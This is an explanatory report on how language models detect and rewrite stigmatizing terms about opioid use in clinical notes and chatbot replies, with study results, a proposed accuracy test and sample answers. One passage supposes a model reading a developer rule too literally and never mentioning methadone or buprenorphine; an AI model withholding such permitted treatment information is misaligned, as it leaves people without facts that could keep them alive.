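Software can search a draft note or a chatbot's answer for words like "addict" and suggest replacements. The search may flag a harmless sentence or miss a contemptuous one, and the replacement may be more polite but less accurate. Researchers have measured search errors much more thoroughly than replacement errors.

### Lexicons and model judges

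The older method searches for every term in a lexicon. It is fast, needs little computing power, and lets anyone see which word caused a flag. But it ignores context. A search for the terms that Zhou and colleagues used could flag an official diagnosis such as "opioid abuse, uncomplicated", or a mention of Narcotics Anonymous, much as Weiner's software counted Alcoholics Anonymous.

*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) examines how often context makes a listed word harmless. Three clinicians labeled passages containing any of 55 words that can express a good or bad opinion of a patient. They judged 54% of 1,015 passages from childbirth notes and 60% of 275 passages from another hospital's discharge summaries to be neutral. For example, "difficult" was neutral in "a difficult extraction" but stigmatizing in "a difficult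 historian".

The newer method is to ask a language model whether the text is stigmatizing. A model can use context, so it can catch doubt or contempt expressed without any listed word. *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes* gives the example of a patient who reports daily palpitations and chest pain "but able to walk several city blocks without issue". No lexicon would include "but", yet here it may suggest that she is exaggerating. The remark may also be a useful observation about her heart. Even expert reviewers found this kind of doubt hard to identify, so a model has no clear standard to learn from.

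Quotations are difficult for both methods. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, did not count a note that a patient felt "stinking drunk" as stigmatizing, because the words were the patient's own. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, treated quotation marks as a possible sign of disbelief, as when a doctor writes that a patient's pain is "still a 10". Each rule is right about some notes, but software that ignores all quotations will miss mockery, and flagging them all will discourage doctors from recording what patients tell them.

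### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of stigmatizing notes that the software finds. Suppose that 20 of 100 notes are stigmatizing, and that software flags 25 notes, 15 of them correctly:

precision = 15 / 25 = 60%

recall = 15 / 20 = 75%

The F1 score combines the two, and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

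Accuracy, the share of all notes that the software classifies correctly, can be misleading. It is 85% in this example, but software that never flagged anything would still score 80%.

Recall is hard to measure because someone has to read the notes that the software did not flag. Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes*, had GPT-4 search 50,000 emergency department notes for biased language, and it flagged 3,229. Reviewers then checked 200 notes, half of them flagged and half not. The reported recall of 95% holds only for that sample. In the full set, GPT-4 flagged just 6.5% of notes, so mistakes among the unflagged notes matter far more. About 84% of the flagged notes in the sample were biased, and so were about 4% of the unflagged ones. In the full set, that would mean:

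found: 3,229 × 0.84 ≈ 2,712

missed: 46,771 × 0.04 ≈ 1,871

recall: 2,712 / (2,712 + 1,871) ≈ 59%

The estimate is rough, because 4% of 100 unflagged notes is only four notes. But it is close to a result from Columbia Nursing, where Zhihong Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT caught about half of the stigmatizing language in 140 notes from two hospitals.

### Five methods on intensive care notes

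Sethi and colleagues compared a keyword search with four ways of using a small version of Meta's Llama 3. They searched about two million intensive care notes from a Boston hospital for terms based on NIDA's list and found 42,641 notes with at least one. Using context rules and a review by an addiction specialist, they labeled 38,552 of these stigmatizing and 4,089 harmless, such as one about a "junky" cough. They then added 34,463 notes without any listed term and labeled them all harmless.

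In the simplest method, the model answered a yes-or-no question about each note. In the second, the prompt also included the few entries from published guidance that best matched the note, and in the third it included every entry. In the fourth, fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on their labeled notes.

The table gives "macro" F1 scores, which average the F1 for stigmatizing notes and the F1 for harmless ones. The outside notes came from intensive care patients in Wisconsin.

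| Method | All test notes | Test notes with a listed term | Outside notes, 50% stigmatizing | Outside notes, 0.72% stigmatizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.978 | 0.759 |
| Model with all the guidance | 0.890 | 0.690 | not tested | not tested |
| Keyword search | 0.680 | 0.340 | 0.849 | 0.699 |

On all test notes, selected guidance worked about as well as all of it, and the question alone scored about 0.05 lower.

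The last column is the most relevant to a hospital, because it has the natural mix of notes. That set had 138 harmless notes for every stigmatizing one, so the F1 for harmless notes must have been about 0.99. For the average to be 0.759, the F1 for stigmatizing notes must have been about 0.53. The model had found nearly all of the same stigmatizing notes in the balanced test, which implies that its precision here, the share of flags that were correct, was only about 36%. Because harmless notes were so common, misjudging a little over 1% of them was enough to produce that many false alarms.

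The comparison probably understates how well keyword searching can work. The software split each note at the spaces and compared single words with the list, so it could not match a phrase and might miss "abuse" before a comma. A better search would catch both, although it would still flag the "junky" cough.

The labels are a bigger problem, because they came from a keyword search too. A note that expressed contempt without using a listed term was labeled harmless, so a model that flagged it was marked wrong. The addiction specialist reviewed these apparent false alarms and found stigma in 10 of the 93 from the fine-tuned model and 22 of the 186 from the model given all the guidance. The original labels had therefore missed some stigma, but most of the false alarms were real mistakes. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to explain its 93 flags, it reversed its answer in 45 cases,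 so its flags need human review.

The most frequent terms concerned alcohol, including "alcohol abuse" and "alcoholic cirrhosis", and no opioid term was in the top five. Sethi and colleagues cite "alcoholic cirrhosis" as language the model recognized without learning it from the guidelines. But the phrase appeared in 4,799 of their labeled notes, so the model probably learned it in training.

### Model size, settings and type of note

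Xavier and colleagues tested how much the results depend on a model's settings. They used 3,643 notes about patients with hospital complications such as falls and infections, and human reviewers had judged 1,783 of the notes stigmatizing. The researchers gave the notes to two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 8 billion. They used three temperature settings, and prompts with or without six labeled examples. These are the results at the lowest temperature, with precision calculated from the reported counts:

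| Model | Examples in prompt | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Yes | 1,677 | 979 | 63% | 94% | 70.2% |
| 8 billion | No | 271 | 31 | 90% | 15% | 57.6% |
| 3 billion | Yes | 516 | 108 | 83% | 29% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | No | 35 | 6 | 85% | 2% | 51.9% |

Without examples, the smaller model was hardly better than software that flags nothing, which would be 51.1% accurate. Examples helped both models but led the larger one to flag more than half of the harmless notes. Many of the false flags were on long notes with neutral descriptions of serious illness. Temperature mattered much less, never changing accuracy by more than three points for the same model and prompt.

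Accuracy also appeared to depend on the type of note. Averaged over all the settings, it was 69.4% for emergency department notes and 55.8% for "plan of care" notes. But the models were about equally good at both. They recognized 84% of harmless emergency notes and 87% of harmless plan-of-care notes, and found 39% and 35% of the stigmatizing ones. The main difference was that 60% of the plan-of-care notes were stigmatizing, compared with 33% of the emergency notes, and the models missed most stigmatizing notes of either type. With the emergency department's mix, accuracy on plan-of-care notes would have been:

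0.67 × 87% + 0.33 × 35% ≈ 70%

Landi and colleagues found that the prompt had a larger effect. When they told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which word to judge, its F1 score rose from 0.34 to 0.78. A much smaller model they fine-tuned on childbirth notes scored 0.96 on similar notes, but only 0.66 on the other hospital's discharge summaries. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published score, even for the same model, and has to test the software on its own notes.

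False alarms can also make records less accurate. A doctor who has to clear a warning whenever a note mentions heroin may stop mentioning it.

### Rewriting posts and notes

*Words Matter* (Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2024), which shares its title with NIDA's handout, was an early attempt at rewriting. It used GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced, to rewrite Reddit posts that stigmatized people who use drugs. The posts came from four forums that were not about drugs, including one for doctors and one for nurses.

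The researchers tried three prompts with each model. The simple prompt only asked for a version without stigma. The detailed prompt told the model to remove labels first, then stereotypes, separation and discrimination, which are elements of Link and Phelan's definition of stigma. It also told the model to rewrite only the relevant parts, keep the meaning and add nothing. The third was the detailed prompt with an added instruction to preserve the writer's tone and sentence structure.

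Five reviewers with computing backgrounds judged the rewrites of 110 posts. For each post, a reviewer compared six versions and chose the least stigmatizing, the most faithful to the original and the best overall. The table shows how often they chose each combination of prompt and model.

| Prompt and model | Least stigmatizing | Most faithful | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, GPT-4 | 40 | 2 | 6 |
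| Simple, Llama 3 | 32 | 2 | 9 |
| Detailed, GPT-4 | 7 | 33 | 24 |
| Detailed, Llama 3 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Detailed with style, GPT-4 | 18 | 49 | 37 |
| Detailed with style, Llama 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

The simple prompt removed the most stigma but was rarely the best at preserving the original post. With that prompt, GPT-4 rewrote an angry attack on decriminalizing drugs as a bland statement that the topic "merits a thoughtful discussion".

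Even the most faithful of six versions may have lost some of the original meaning. In an example from the winning combination, the writer claims that people who start using drugs "usually end up dead". The rewrite says that "the outcomes are often heartbreaking", which removes an exaggeration but also any mention of death. The detailed prompt contains a different error. Although the prompt's instructions rule out new information, its sample rewrite changes "My mom is an addict" to "My mom has a substance use disorder", which adds a diagnosis that the writer may have no basis for making.

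A reworded medical note could lose facts that affect treatment. In the study by Apakama and colleagues, reviewers gave GPT-4's suggestions an average of 9.6 out of 10, where 5 meant no change and 10 meant much improved. But one passage GPT-4 flagged as judgmental described a patient "snorting and injecting heroin to cope with pain". A doctor needs to know about the injecting because it can cause serious infections. A rewrite that mentioned only "substance use" might score well for reducing bias even though it left out the injecting.

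### Which studies measured accuracy

Only the Columbia study rated medical accuracy after changing the wording of clinical notes. ChatGPT's rewrites scored between 2.7 and 3.0 out of 3, but Columbia Nursing gives that range for respectful wording and medical accuracy together and does not report separate results for notes about opioid use disorder.

The other studies measured something else. Apakama and colleagues rated the improvement in wording, and Bouzoubaa and colleagues rated faithfulness to a Reddit post, which may itself be wrong about drugs. As Mass General Brigham describes it, Wang's study found that an instruction greatly reduced stigmatizing language, but it tested only the terms. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite hostile notes and measured the treatment choices that followed, not whether the rewrites kept every fact. Sethi and colleagues only detected the language, and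 left rewriting it without changing its meaning to future work. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes plans for a system that would do both.

None of these studies compared the accuracy of answers about OUD with and without an instruction on terminology, so there is no good evidence on whether avoiding the labels makes such answers less accurate.

### A paired test

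Researchers could settle this by asking a model the same questions about OUD twice, once with an instruction on terminology and once without. Clinicians who treat OUD would check each answer for errors and omissions and rate its reading level, without knowing whether the model had received the instruction. An answer would fail if an error or omission could change what a reader does, such as leaving out the risk of overdose when someone returns to heroin after a break. The researchers would report reading level separately, because a correct answer can still be too hard to read.

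The aim would be to rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss matters. Suppose they choose three percentage points, such as a fall from 90% to 87% in the share of answers that pass. Suppose also that in 6% of pairs one answer passes and the other fails. The number of questions they need is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.03² ≈ 412

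The value 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly approving an instruction that lowers the pass rate by three percentage points. The value 0.842 gives an 80% chance of approving an instruction that doesn't lower the pass rate. Pairing requires far fewer questions, because questions on which both answers pass or both fail add no noise to the comparison. With different questions in each group and a pass rate of 90%, the researchers would need about 1,240 questions per group.

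In about 25 of the 412 pairs, one answer would pass and the other would fail. Suppose only the answer without the instruction passes in 14 of them, and only the answer with it passes in 11. The observed loss is 3 answers in 412, or 0.7 points. The margin of error adds about 2.0 points, so the true loss is probably below 2.7 points and the instruction is acceptable. If the split were 16 to 9, the loss could be as high as 3.7 points and the instruction would not be acceptable. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case, and a careless reader could take the second result as proof that the instruction was harmless.

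The 6% disagreement rate is a guess that a pilot study should check. If 12% of pairs disagreed, the test would need about 825 questions. A three-point margin may also be too generous for mistakes that could kill someone. Ruling out a one-point loss would take about 3,700 questions at 6% disagreement. A model could easily answer that many, but it is a lot for clinicians to read.

### Hiding the wording from the raters

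The wording can reveal which answer followed the instruction, since an answer that calls patients "addicts" almost certainly did not. A clinician who dislikes the word may mark that answer down for its medical content too, which could hide a real loss of accuracy caused by the instruction. A clinician who resents rules about language might favor that answer instead.

Software could mask the labels, as in the proposed test with Ms. Lee, but this would also hide some of the errors that a test for lost accuracy should detect. Suppose someone asks whether their father is an addict because he feels ill whenever he misses a dose of prescribed oxycodone. One answer explains that he is physically dependent, and the other calls him "a person with opioid use disorder", although nothing in the question supports that diagnosis. If the software changed both descriptions to "the patient", it would remove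 the unsupported diagnosis from the second answer.

One group of clinicians could read the masked answers and judge the advice about treatment, overdose and withdrawal. A second group would see the facts of each case and the original term, and judge only whether the term was correct. An answer would pass only if both groups approved it.

Masking may not be enough, because the instruction could also make answers longer or more formal. The researchers should ask each clinician to guess which answers followed the instruction. If about half the guesses are right, as expected by chance, the masking probably worked. If many more are right, the researchers could have new raters judge a list of the medical claims in each answer, with the original style removed.

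## Choosing accurate words in particular answers

A more respectful term can be less accurate. The committee for the 1987 edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual agreed on what addiction was but worried that the word would stigmatize patients. It chose "dependence" by a single vote, according to *Recommended Use of Terminology in Addiction Medicine* (Saitz, Miller and colleagues, 2020). But doctors already used "dependence" for the body's ordinary adaptation to a drug. In 2006 the director of NIDA and two colleagues called the choice "a serious mistake". They wrote that clinicians were confusing tolerance and withdrawal with addiction, and that patients who needed more pain medication were suffering as a result.

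### One word, several meanings

Changing "addict" to "person with opioid use disorder" adds two claims, that the drug is an opioid and that the person meets the criteria for a diagnosis. Someone who has only heard a neighbor called an addict doesn't know whether either is true. "Person who uses heroin" is accurate if the neighbor is known only to take heroin, and "person who uses drugs" is accurate if the drug is unknown. Both phrases would be wrong if the neighbor stopped last year. NIDA also asks clinicians to give the severity of the disorder. A language model can copy the severity from a record but can't work it out from a label.

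| Term | What it might mean | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| addict, junkie | Has a diagnosis of OUD | person with opioid use disorder |
| | Uses opioids, and nothing else is known | person who uses opioids |
| | Used opioids in the past | person who used to use opioids |
| | Has withdrawal when a prescribed opioid stops | person who is physically dependent on prescribed oxycodone |
| drug abuser | Uses an illegal drug | person who uses heroin |
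| | Takes a prescription differently from how the doctor ordered it | person who takes more oxycodone than prescribed |
| clean | Negative test | tested negative for fentanyl |
| | Abstinence | has not used any opioids since March |
| | Stability on medication | takes buprenorphine and no other opioids |
| dirty | Positive test | tested positive for morphine |
| addicted baby | Withdrawal after birth | newborn with opioid withdrawal |
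| | Exposure without known withdrawal | newborn exposed to opioids before birth |

"Clean" has the most misleading replacements. The National Institutes of Health suggests "sober" or "not using drugs", but people disagree about whether someone on methadone is sober. For urine tests, the Maryland Department of Health offers "negative for substance X" or "as expected", which can mean opposite things. A patient on methadone should test positive for it, and a negative result could mean that the patient has stopped taking it. "Tested negative" also needs the name of the drug, because many routine opiate tests do not detect fentanyl.

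"Addicted baby" is always a medical error. ONDCP's *Language Matters for Pregnant Women & Babies* (2021), a one-page guide from the White House drug policy office, recommends replacing it with "newborn with drug withdrawal", and replacing "drug baby" with "newborn exposed to a substance". A writer should not use the two replacements interchangeably, because some exposed babies never develop withdrawal. It also helps to state whether the mother was taking prescribed medication. Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman (2021), in *Drug dependence is not addiction*, report that many states require doctors to notify child welfare authorities about babies whose mothers took methadone or buprenorphine as treatment.

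### Advice from medical bodies and AI developers

Addiction medicine specialists agree on rejecting "addict" and "junkie" but disagree about some of the replacements. Saitz and colleagues, who all edited the field's main American textbook, prefer "person with addiction" or "person with a substance use disorder". They object to "misuse", which NIDA recommends for prescription drugs, because it can make a serious disorder sound like a mistake or a choice. They also think "addicted" too often confuses addiction with physical dependence, whereas NIH accepts "person addicted to". Maryland's guide replaces "addict" with "drug user", although NIDA discourages "user". A hospital that gives a language model a word list therefore has to choose between conflicting recommendations.

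The American Society of Addiction Medicine, the US professional body for the field, has archived its policy statement on terminology. The society's current definitions, in its *Glossary of Addiction* (2021), cover addiction and the medications used to treat it, but not labels for people.

AI developers publish rules about tone that bear on these labels only indirectly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, asks them to avoid "any judgment, stigmatization, or dismissiveness" in conversations about mental health. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude not to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance or sound preachy or paternalistic. It also asks Claude to treat users with basic dignity and to give weight to the interests of other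 people mentioned in a conversation. None of these passages mentions "addict", "junkie" or any other label for people who use drugs, so applying them to those words is an interpretation.

Both companies' rules suggest that when a user writes "junkie", a model should leave the word out of its answer and not scold the user for it. But one of OpenAI's rules could make an answer about opioids worse. In the same section on mental health, OpenAI asks its models not to give diagnoses or recommend specific treatments or medication. The first part is sensible here because it rules out turning "addict" into a diagnosis. But a model that took the second part too literally might never mention methadone or buprenorphine. It can instead explain what these medications do and leave the choice between them to the person and a doctor.

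### A general question about treatment

Suppose someone asks, "What actually works for heroin addiction?" A good answer could be:

> Methadone and buprenorphine work best. Both are opioids that, taken in steady doses under medical care, prevent withdrawal and reduce craving. They roughly halve the risk of dying while a person takes them, and many people need them for years. Counseling can help too, but you can start medication without waiting for it. Doctors call the condition opioid use disorder, a useful term when you search for a clinic.

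The answer doesn't label people with the disorder because it doesn't need to. It keeps the questioner's word "addiction", which both NIDA and most of the patients surveyed accept. The last sentence introduces the official term on the judgement that it will help the reader find care, but no experiment has tested this.

The most important fact in the answer is how treatment affects deaths. Szalavitz and colleagues write that methadone and buprenorphine are the only treatments proven to cut the death rate from OUD by half or more. The study they cite followed patients in England but did not randomly assign their treatment, so "roughly halve" is safer than a precise figure.

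Respecting patients doesn't require hiding that these medications are opioids. Saitz and colleagues rightly object to "substitution therapy", but they go too far when they write that the treatments don't reproduce the effects of illicit drugs. Methadone acts on the same receptors in the brain as heroin, which is why it can hold off withdrawal. But a steady, supervised dose lets a person live without the cycle of intoxication and withdrawal or the risk of an unknown dose from a dealer.

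"Medication-assisted treatment" is less accurate than "medication". It implies that counseling is the real treatment, but Saitz and colleagues point out that the medications work on their own and that studies often find no added benefit from counseling. The American Society of Addiction Medicine wants to replace the abbreviation MAT with "addiction medications". "Medication for opioid use disorder" is more precise when the question is only about opioids.

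### A user who writes "I'm an addict"

A user writes, "I'm an addict, three weeks clean, and I'm scared I'll use this weekend." The model could reply:

> It makes sense to be scared, and it's good that you're thinking about it before the weekend. Could someone you trust stay with you? If you've had no opioids for three weeks, your tolerance has dropped, and the dose you used to take could kill you. It's important to keep naloxone in the house and make sure someone else knows how to use it. If you already take methadone or buprenorphine, I'd urge you to keep taking it, and if you don't, to ask a doctor about starting, today if you can.

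English makes this easier than it sounds, because "you" needs no noun. The answer neither repeats "addict" nor replaces it.

Repeating the user's word can make sense, because someone who has learned to say "addict" at meetings may find clinical language cold. But some people who call themselves addicts don't want to hear it from anyone else, and one message rarely reveals how a particular user feels. A language model is also an outsider, and Michael Botticelli, a former head of the White House drug policy office, says in MDLinx's *The evolving language of addiction* that members of a community can call themselves things that outsiders may not.

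Correcting the user would be worse. Saitz and colleagues make no recommendation about what people with the disorder should call themselves. They think some people clearly benefit from calling themselves addicts, though accepting the label has not been shown to be necessary for a good outcome. A model has no better grounds for telling this user to stop using the word, and the user has a more urgent problem.

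Patient surveys support caution about the label, but nobody appears to have compared repeating the user's label, correcting it and using neutral wording to see which keeps people talking or gets them into treatment. Addressing the user as "you" rather than by a label is therefore a judgement, though one with little downside. But if the user wants help with a Narcotics Anonymous speech that begins "I'm Dana, and I'm an addict", the model should leave that sentence alone, because it is how Dana describes herself and is customary at these meetings.

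The word "clean" matters more to this answer than "addict". A person who has taken no opioids for three weeks has lost much of their tolerance, while someone who is "clean" on daily methadone still has a good deal of it. Adding heroin to methadone is also dangerous, because the two drugs together can stop a person's breathing. The sample answer covers both possibilities without first asking the user to define the word.

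### A parent who writes "my junkie son"

A parent writes, "My junkie son gets out of rehab on Friday. What do I need to do?" One possible answer is:

> If your son was using opioids, I'd get naloxone before Friday and learn how to give it. His tolerance has probably dropped in rehab, so a dose he used to survive could now kill him. I'd also ask him whether he's on methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone. If he is, I'd help him keep getting it and wouldn't press him to stop. If he isn't, I'd help him see a doctor about it this week.

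"Your son" is shorter than "your son with opioid use disorder" and requires fewer assumptions, because the parent has not named a drug or a diagnosis. It is also warmer than any of the recommended terms.

A short reply to the frightened parent should explain naloxone before it objects to "junkie". The parent wants to know how to keep the son alive, and a paragraph about vocabulary would delay that information and might make the parent defensive. There are still good reasons to object, since the word probably hurts the son, most patients reject it, and an answer that ignores it may seem to approve. *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems* acknowledges the objection that "word policing" can provoke resistance, and answers that better language should be one part of a wider reform. A wider reform can work on language and treatment at the same time, but a short reply has to put one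 of them first.

Replying without the word "junkie", and without commenting on it, is a reasonable compromise. The parent may even pick up the reply's wording, as some readers of GPT-4's answers may have done in Mittal's trial. The evidence for leaving the word out is fairly good, but the decision not to comment on it is mostly a judgement about the parent's needs.

What the model should correct depends on the request. If the parent asks for help writing a letter to the son, the model should suggest removing "junkie" and explain that the word may make him stop reading. If the parent writes that methadone is "just another addiction", the model should correct this even though the parent did not ask, because a false belief about treatment is more dangerous than a rude word. Szalavitz and colleagues report that people have overdosed after stopping their medication to please relatives or support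 groups who held this belief.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A user's manner can shift a model's tone and style without any explicit request, but only an explicit instruction should change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. The model therefore has good reason to answer the blunt parent bluntly, but it should not go along with a mistake about methadone. But a model that adapts to the user's style could start writing "junkie" too, so a hospital or charity that runs a chatbot for families should rule that out in its standing instructions.

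### A record that contains "drug abuser"

A doctor asks a model to summarize an emergency department record. The notes describe a 45-year-old man as a "known drug abuser" with an abscess on his left forearm. He says he has not injected anything recently. His urine is positive for opiates, and he has been taking morphine since an operation last month. The summary might read:

> A 45-year-old man has an abscess on his left forearm. He reports no recent injection. His urine tested positive for opiates, which his prescribed morphine could explain. An earlier note refers to past or current drug use but does not name a drug or give a diagnosis.

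Changing "known drug abuser" to "patient with opioid use disorder" would invent a diagnosis, even though it would look like good practice. The original phrase is too vague to translate. *Optimizing Opioid Use in Pain Management* defines abuse as intentional non-medical use, while *Management of chronic pain with chronic opioid therapy* defines it as misuse with consequences, such as an accident or legal trouble. The man could meet either definition, or the note's writer may have had neither in mind. Deleting the phrase would also be a mistake, because a history of injecting would change how a doctor thinks about an abscess.

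A diagnosis code elsewhere in the record would not settle whether a patient has opioid use disorder (OUD). Szalavitz and colleagues describe a review of 520 US veterans whose records had a code for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7% clearly had OUD, and nearly a fifth were taking long-term opioids for pain with no sign of addiction. The first figure may understate the codes' accuracy a little, since "opioid use" does not necessarily mean a disorder. But *Validating opioid use disorder diagnoses in administrative data* reports a smaller study of 90 veterans that counted only the codes for abuse and dependence, and an expert panel still judged 29% of those diagnoses likely to be inaccurate. The paper notes that the panel saw only about four months of notes for each patient, while the diagnosis allows twelve months for symptoms to appear.

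The same commentary cites a study outside the veterans' system in which codes picked up 59% of patients with OUD and correctly left out 93% of those without it. How far a doctor can trust a code with that accuracy depends on where the patient comes from. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients in a general hospital have OUD:

correct codes: 50 × 0.59 ≈ 30

wrong codes: 950 × 0.07 ≈ 67

share of codes that are correct: 30 / 97 ≈ 31%

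In an addiction clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have OUD, the same calculation gives 89%. A model summarizing a record should therefore write "the record contains a code for opioid dependence" unless a clinician's note supports the diagnosis. The codes also missed 41% of the patients who had the disorder, so the absence of a code doesn't rule it out.

The coding studies are good evidence against inferring a diagnosis. The experiments with hostile notes are weaker evidence for leaving out the label, because none of them tested "drug abuser" on its own. Whether the summary should quote the phrase depends on who will read it. A doctor treating the abscess needs the missing facts more than the insult, but a lawyer or hospital auditor investigating how staff treated the man needs the exact words.

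### Quotations and historical texts

A historian gives the model a hospital superintendent's report from 1936 and asks for a summary. The superintendent wrote that the hospital had admitted 40 addicts and discharged 12 as cured. An accurate summary would be:

> The superintendent reported that the hospital admitted 40 "addicts" in 1936 and discharged 12 as "cured". He defined neither word, so these figures can't be compared with modern ones for opioid use disorder.

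"Forty people with opioid use disorder" would be an anachronism, because the diagnosis dates from 2013 and nobody assessed these patients against its criteria. Some of them may have used cocaine rather than opioids. Modern wording would also hide how the hospital regarded its patients, which the historian may be studying. Similarly, the members of the Dutch "junkie unions" chose that name, and translating it as "unions of people who use drugs" would lose the point of it.

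OpenAI's closest guidance concerns much more offensive language. OpenAI lets its models translate, paraphrase or summarize offensive text that a user supplies, as long as they add nothing offensive of their own. In one of its examples, a model quotes an antisemitic leaflet for a user who wants to understand propaganda. OpenAI considers the answer acceptable because it marks the quotation clearly and explains the harm. A model quoting "addict" from a 1936 report can explain less. Quotation marks and a date are enough, and a historian doesn't need a warning that the language is outdated.

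The argument rests on accuracy, because none of the experiments tested how readers react to a label that is marked as a quotation. In medical notes, quotation marks can look like mockery. When a note has to record a patient's own words, "he describes himself as an addict" is clearer than "addict" alone in quotation marks.

### A patient who takes opioids as prescribed

A woman writes, "I've taken oxycodone exactly as prescribed since my back surgery two years ago. If I miss a dose I get sweaty and sick. Am I an addict?" She needs a direct answer:

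> What you describe is physical dependence. It happens to nearly everyone who takes an opioid for months, and on its own it isn't addiction. Signs of addiction are craving the drug, taking more than you're prescribed, or continuing to take it even though it's harming you. If any of those sound familiar, I'd suggest telling your doctor, because treatment works well. Either way, it's safer not to stop suddenly. If you'd like to take less, your doctor can help you reduce the dose slowly.

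Here the model has to use her word "addict", or at least "addiction", because she asked about it. Replying that she "may be a person with opioid use disorder" would be polite but probably false. The DSM-5 exception for medically supervised use supports the distinction between taking prescribed opioids and being addicted to them, and Szalavitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8% or fewer of patients on long-term opioids for chronic pain develop addiction.

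That 8% is also why the answer shouldn't simply tell her she isn't an addict. She has mentioned only withdrawal, and a flat "no" would also be a diagnosis. How many questions to ask before answering is a matter of judgement. The sample answer lists the warning signs and lets her compare them with her own experience, which takes less time than an interview and doesn't sound like an accusation.

The answer should warn against stopping suddenly even though she didn't ask about it. Szalavitz and colleagues cite research in which pain patients taken off opioids against their will had three times the risk of dying from an overdose. Part of that link may reflect doctors' reasons for stopping the prescriptions, such as a patient who already seemed to be doing badly. Even so, a woman who has just learned that she is "dependent" might throw her tablets away, and the warning takes only one sentence.

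### Plain words for serious risks

Respectful wording about a person becomes harmful when it also makes the danger vague. "People who return to use after a period of abstinence may experience adverse outcomes" contains no stigmatizing term, but a worried father could read it without learning that his daughter might die. "After a month off heroin, her old dose could kill her" is just as respectful and much more useful. Similarly, "Some individuals find pharmacotherapy beneficial" omits that medication reduces deaths, which is the main reason to take it.

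Some professional terms have this effect even when they are accurate. Saitz and colleagues prefer "withdrawal management" to "detoxification", and "return to use" or "recurrence" to "relapse". Doctors will understand all of these. A person who asks whether detox is enough should get an answer that uses the word "detox", because that is the service they will look for. The answer matters because someone who gets through withdrawal without further treatment has less tolerance and still has the disorder. Saitz and colleagues expect "relapse" to stay in use, and object mainly to the idea that a person has either relapsed or not, with nothing in between.

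Length can also get in the way. The following sentence follows every rule on NIDA's list:

> A person with opioid use disorder who stops methadone is at greater risk of overdose than one who continues it.

It has 25 words. "People who stop methadone are more likely to overdose than those who stay on it" has 15 and loses no information, since the answer has presumably already named the disorder. Readability is therefore not a good reason to go back to "addict".
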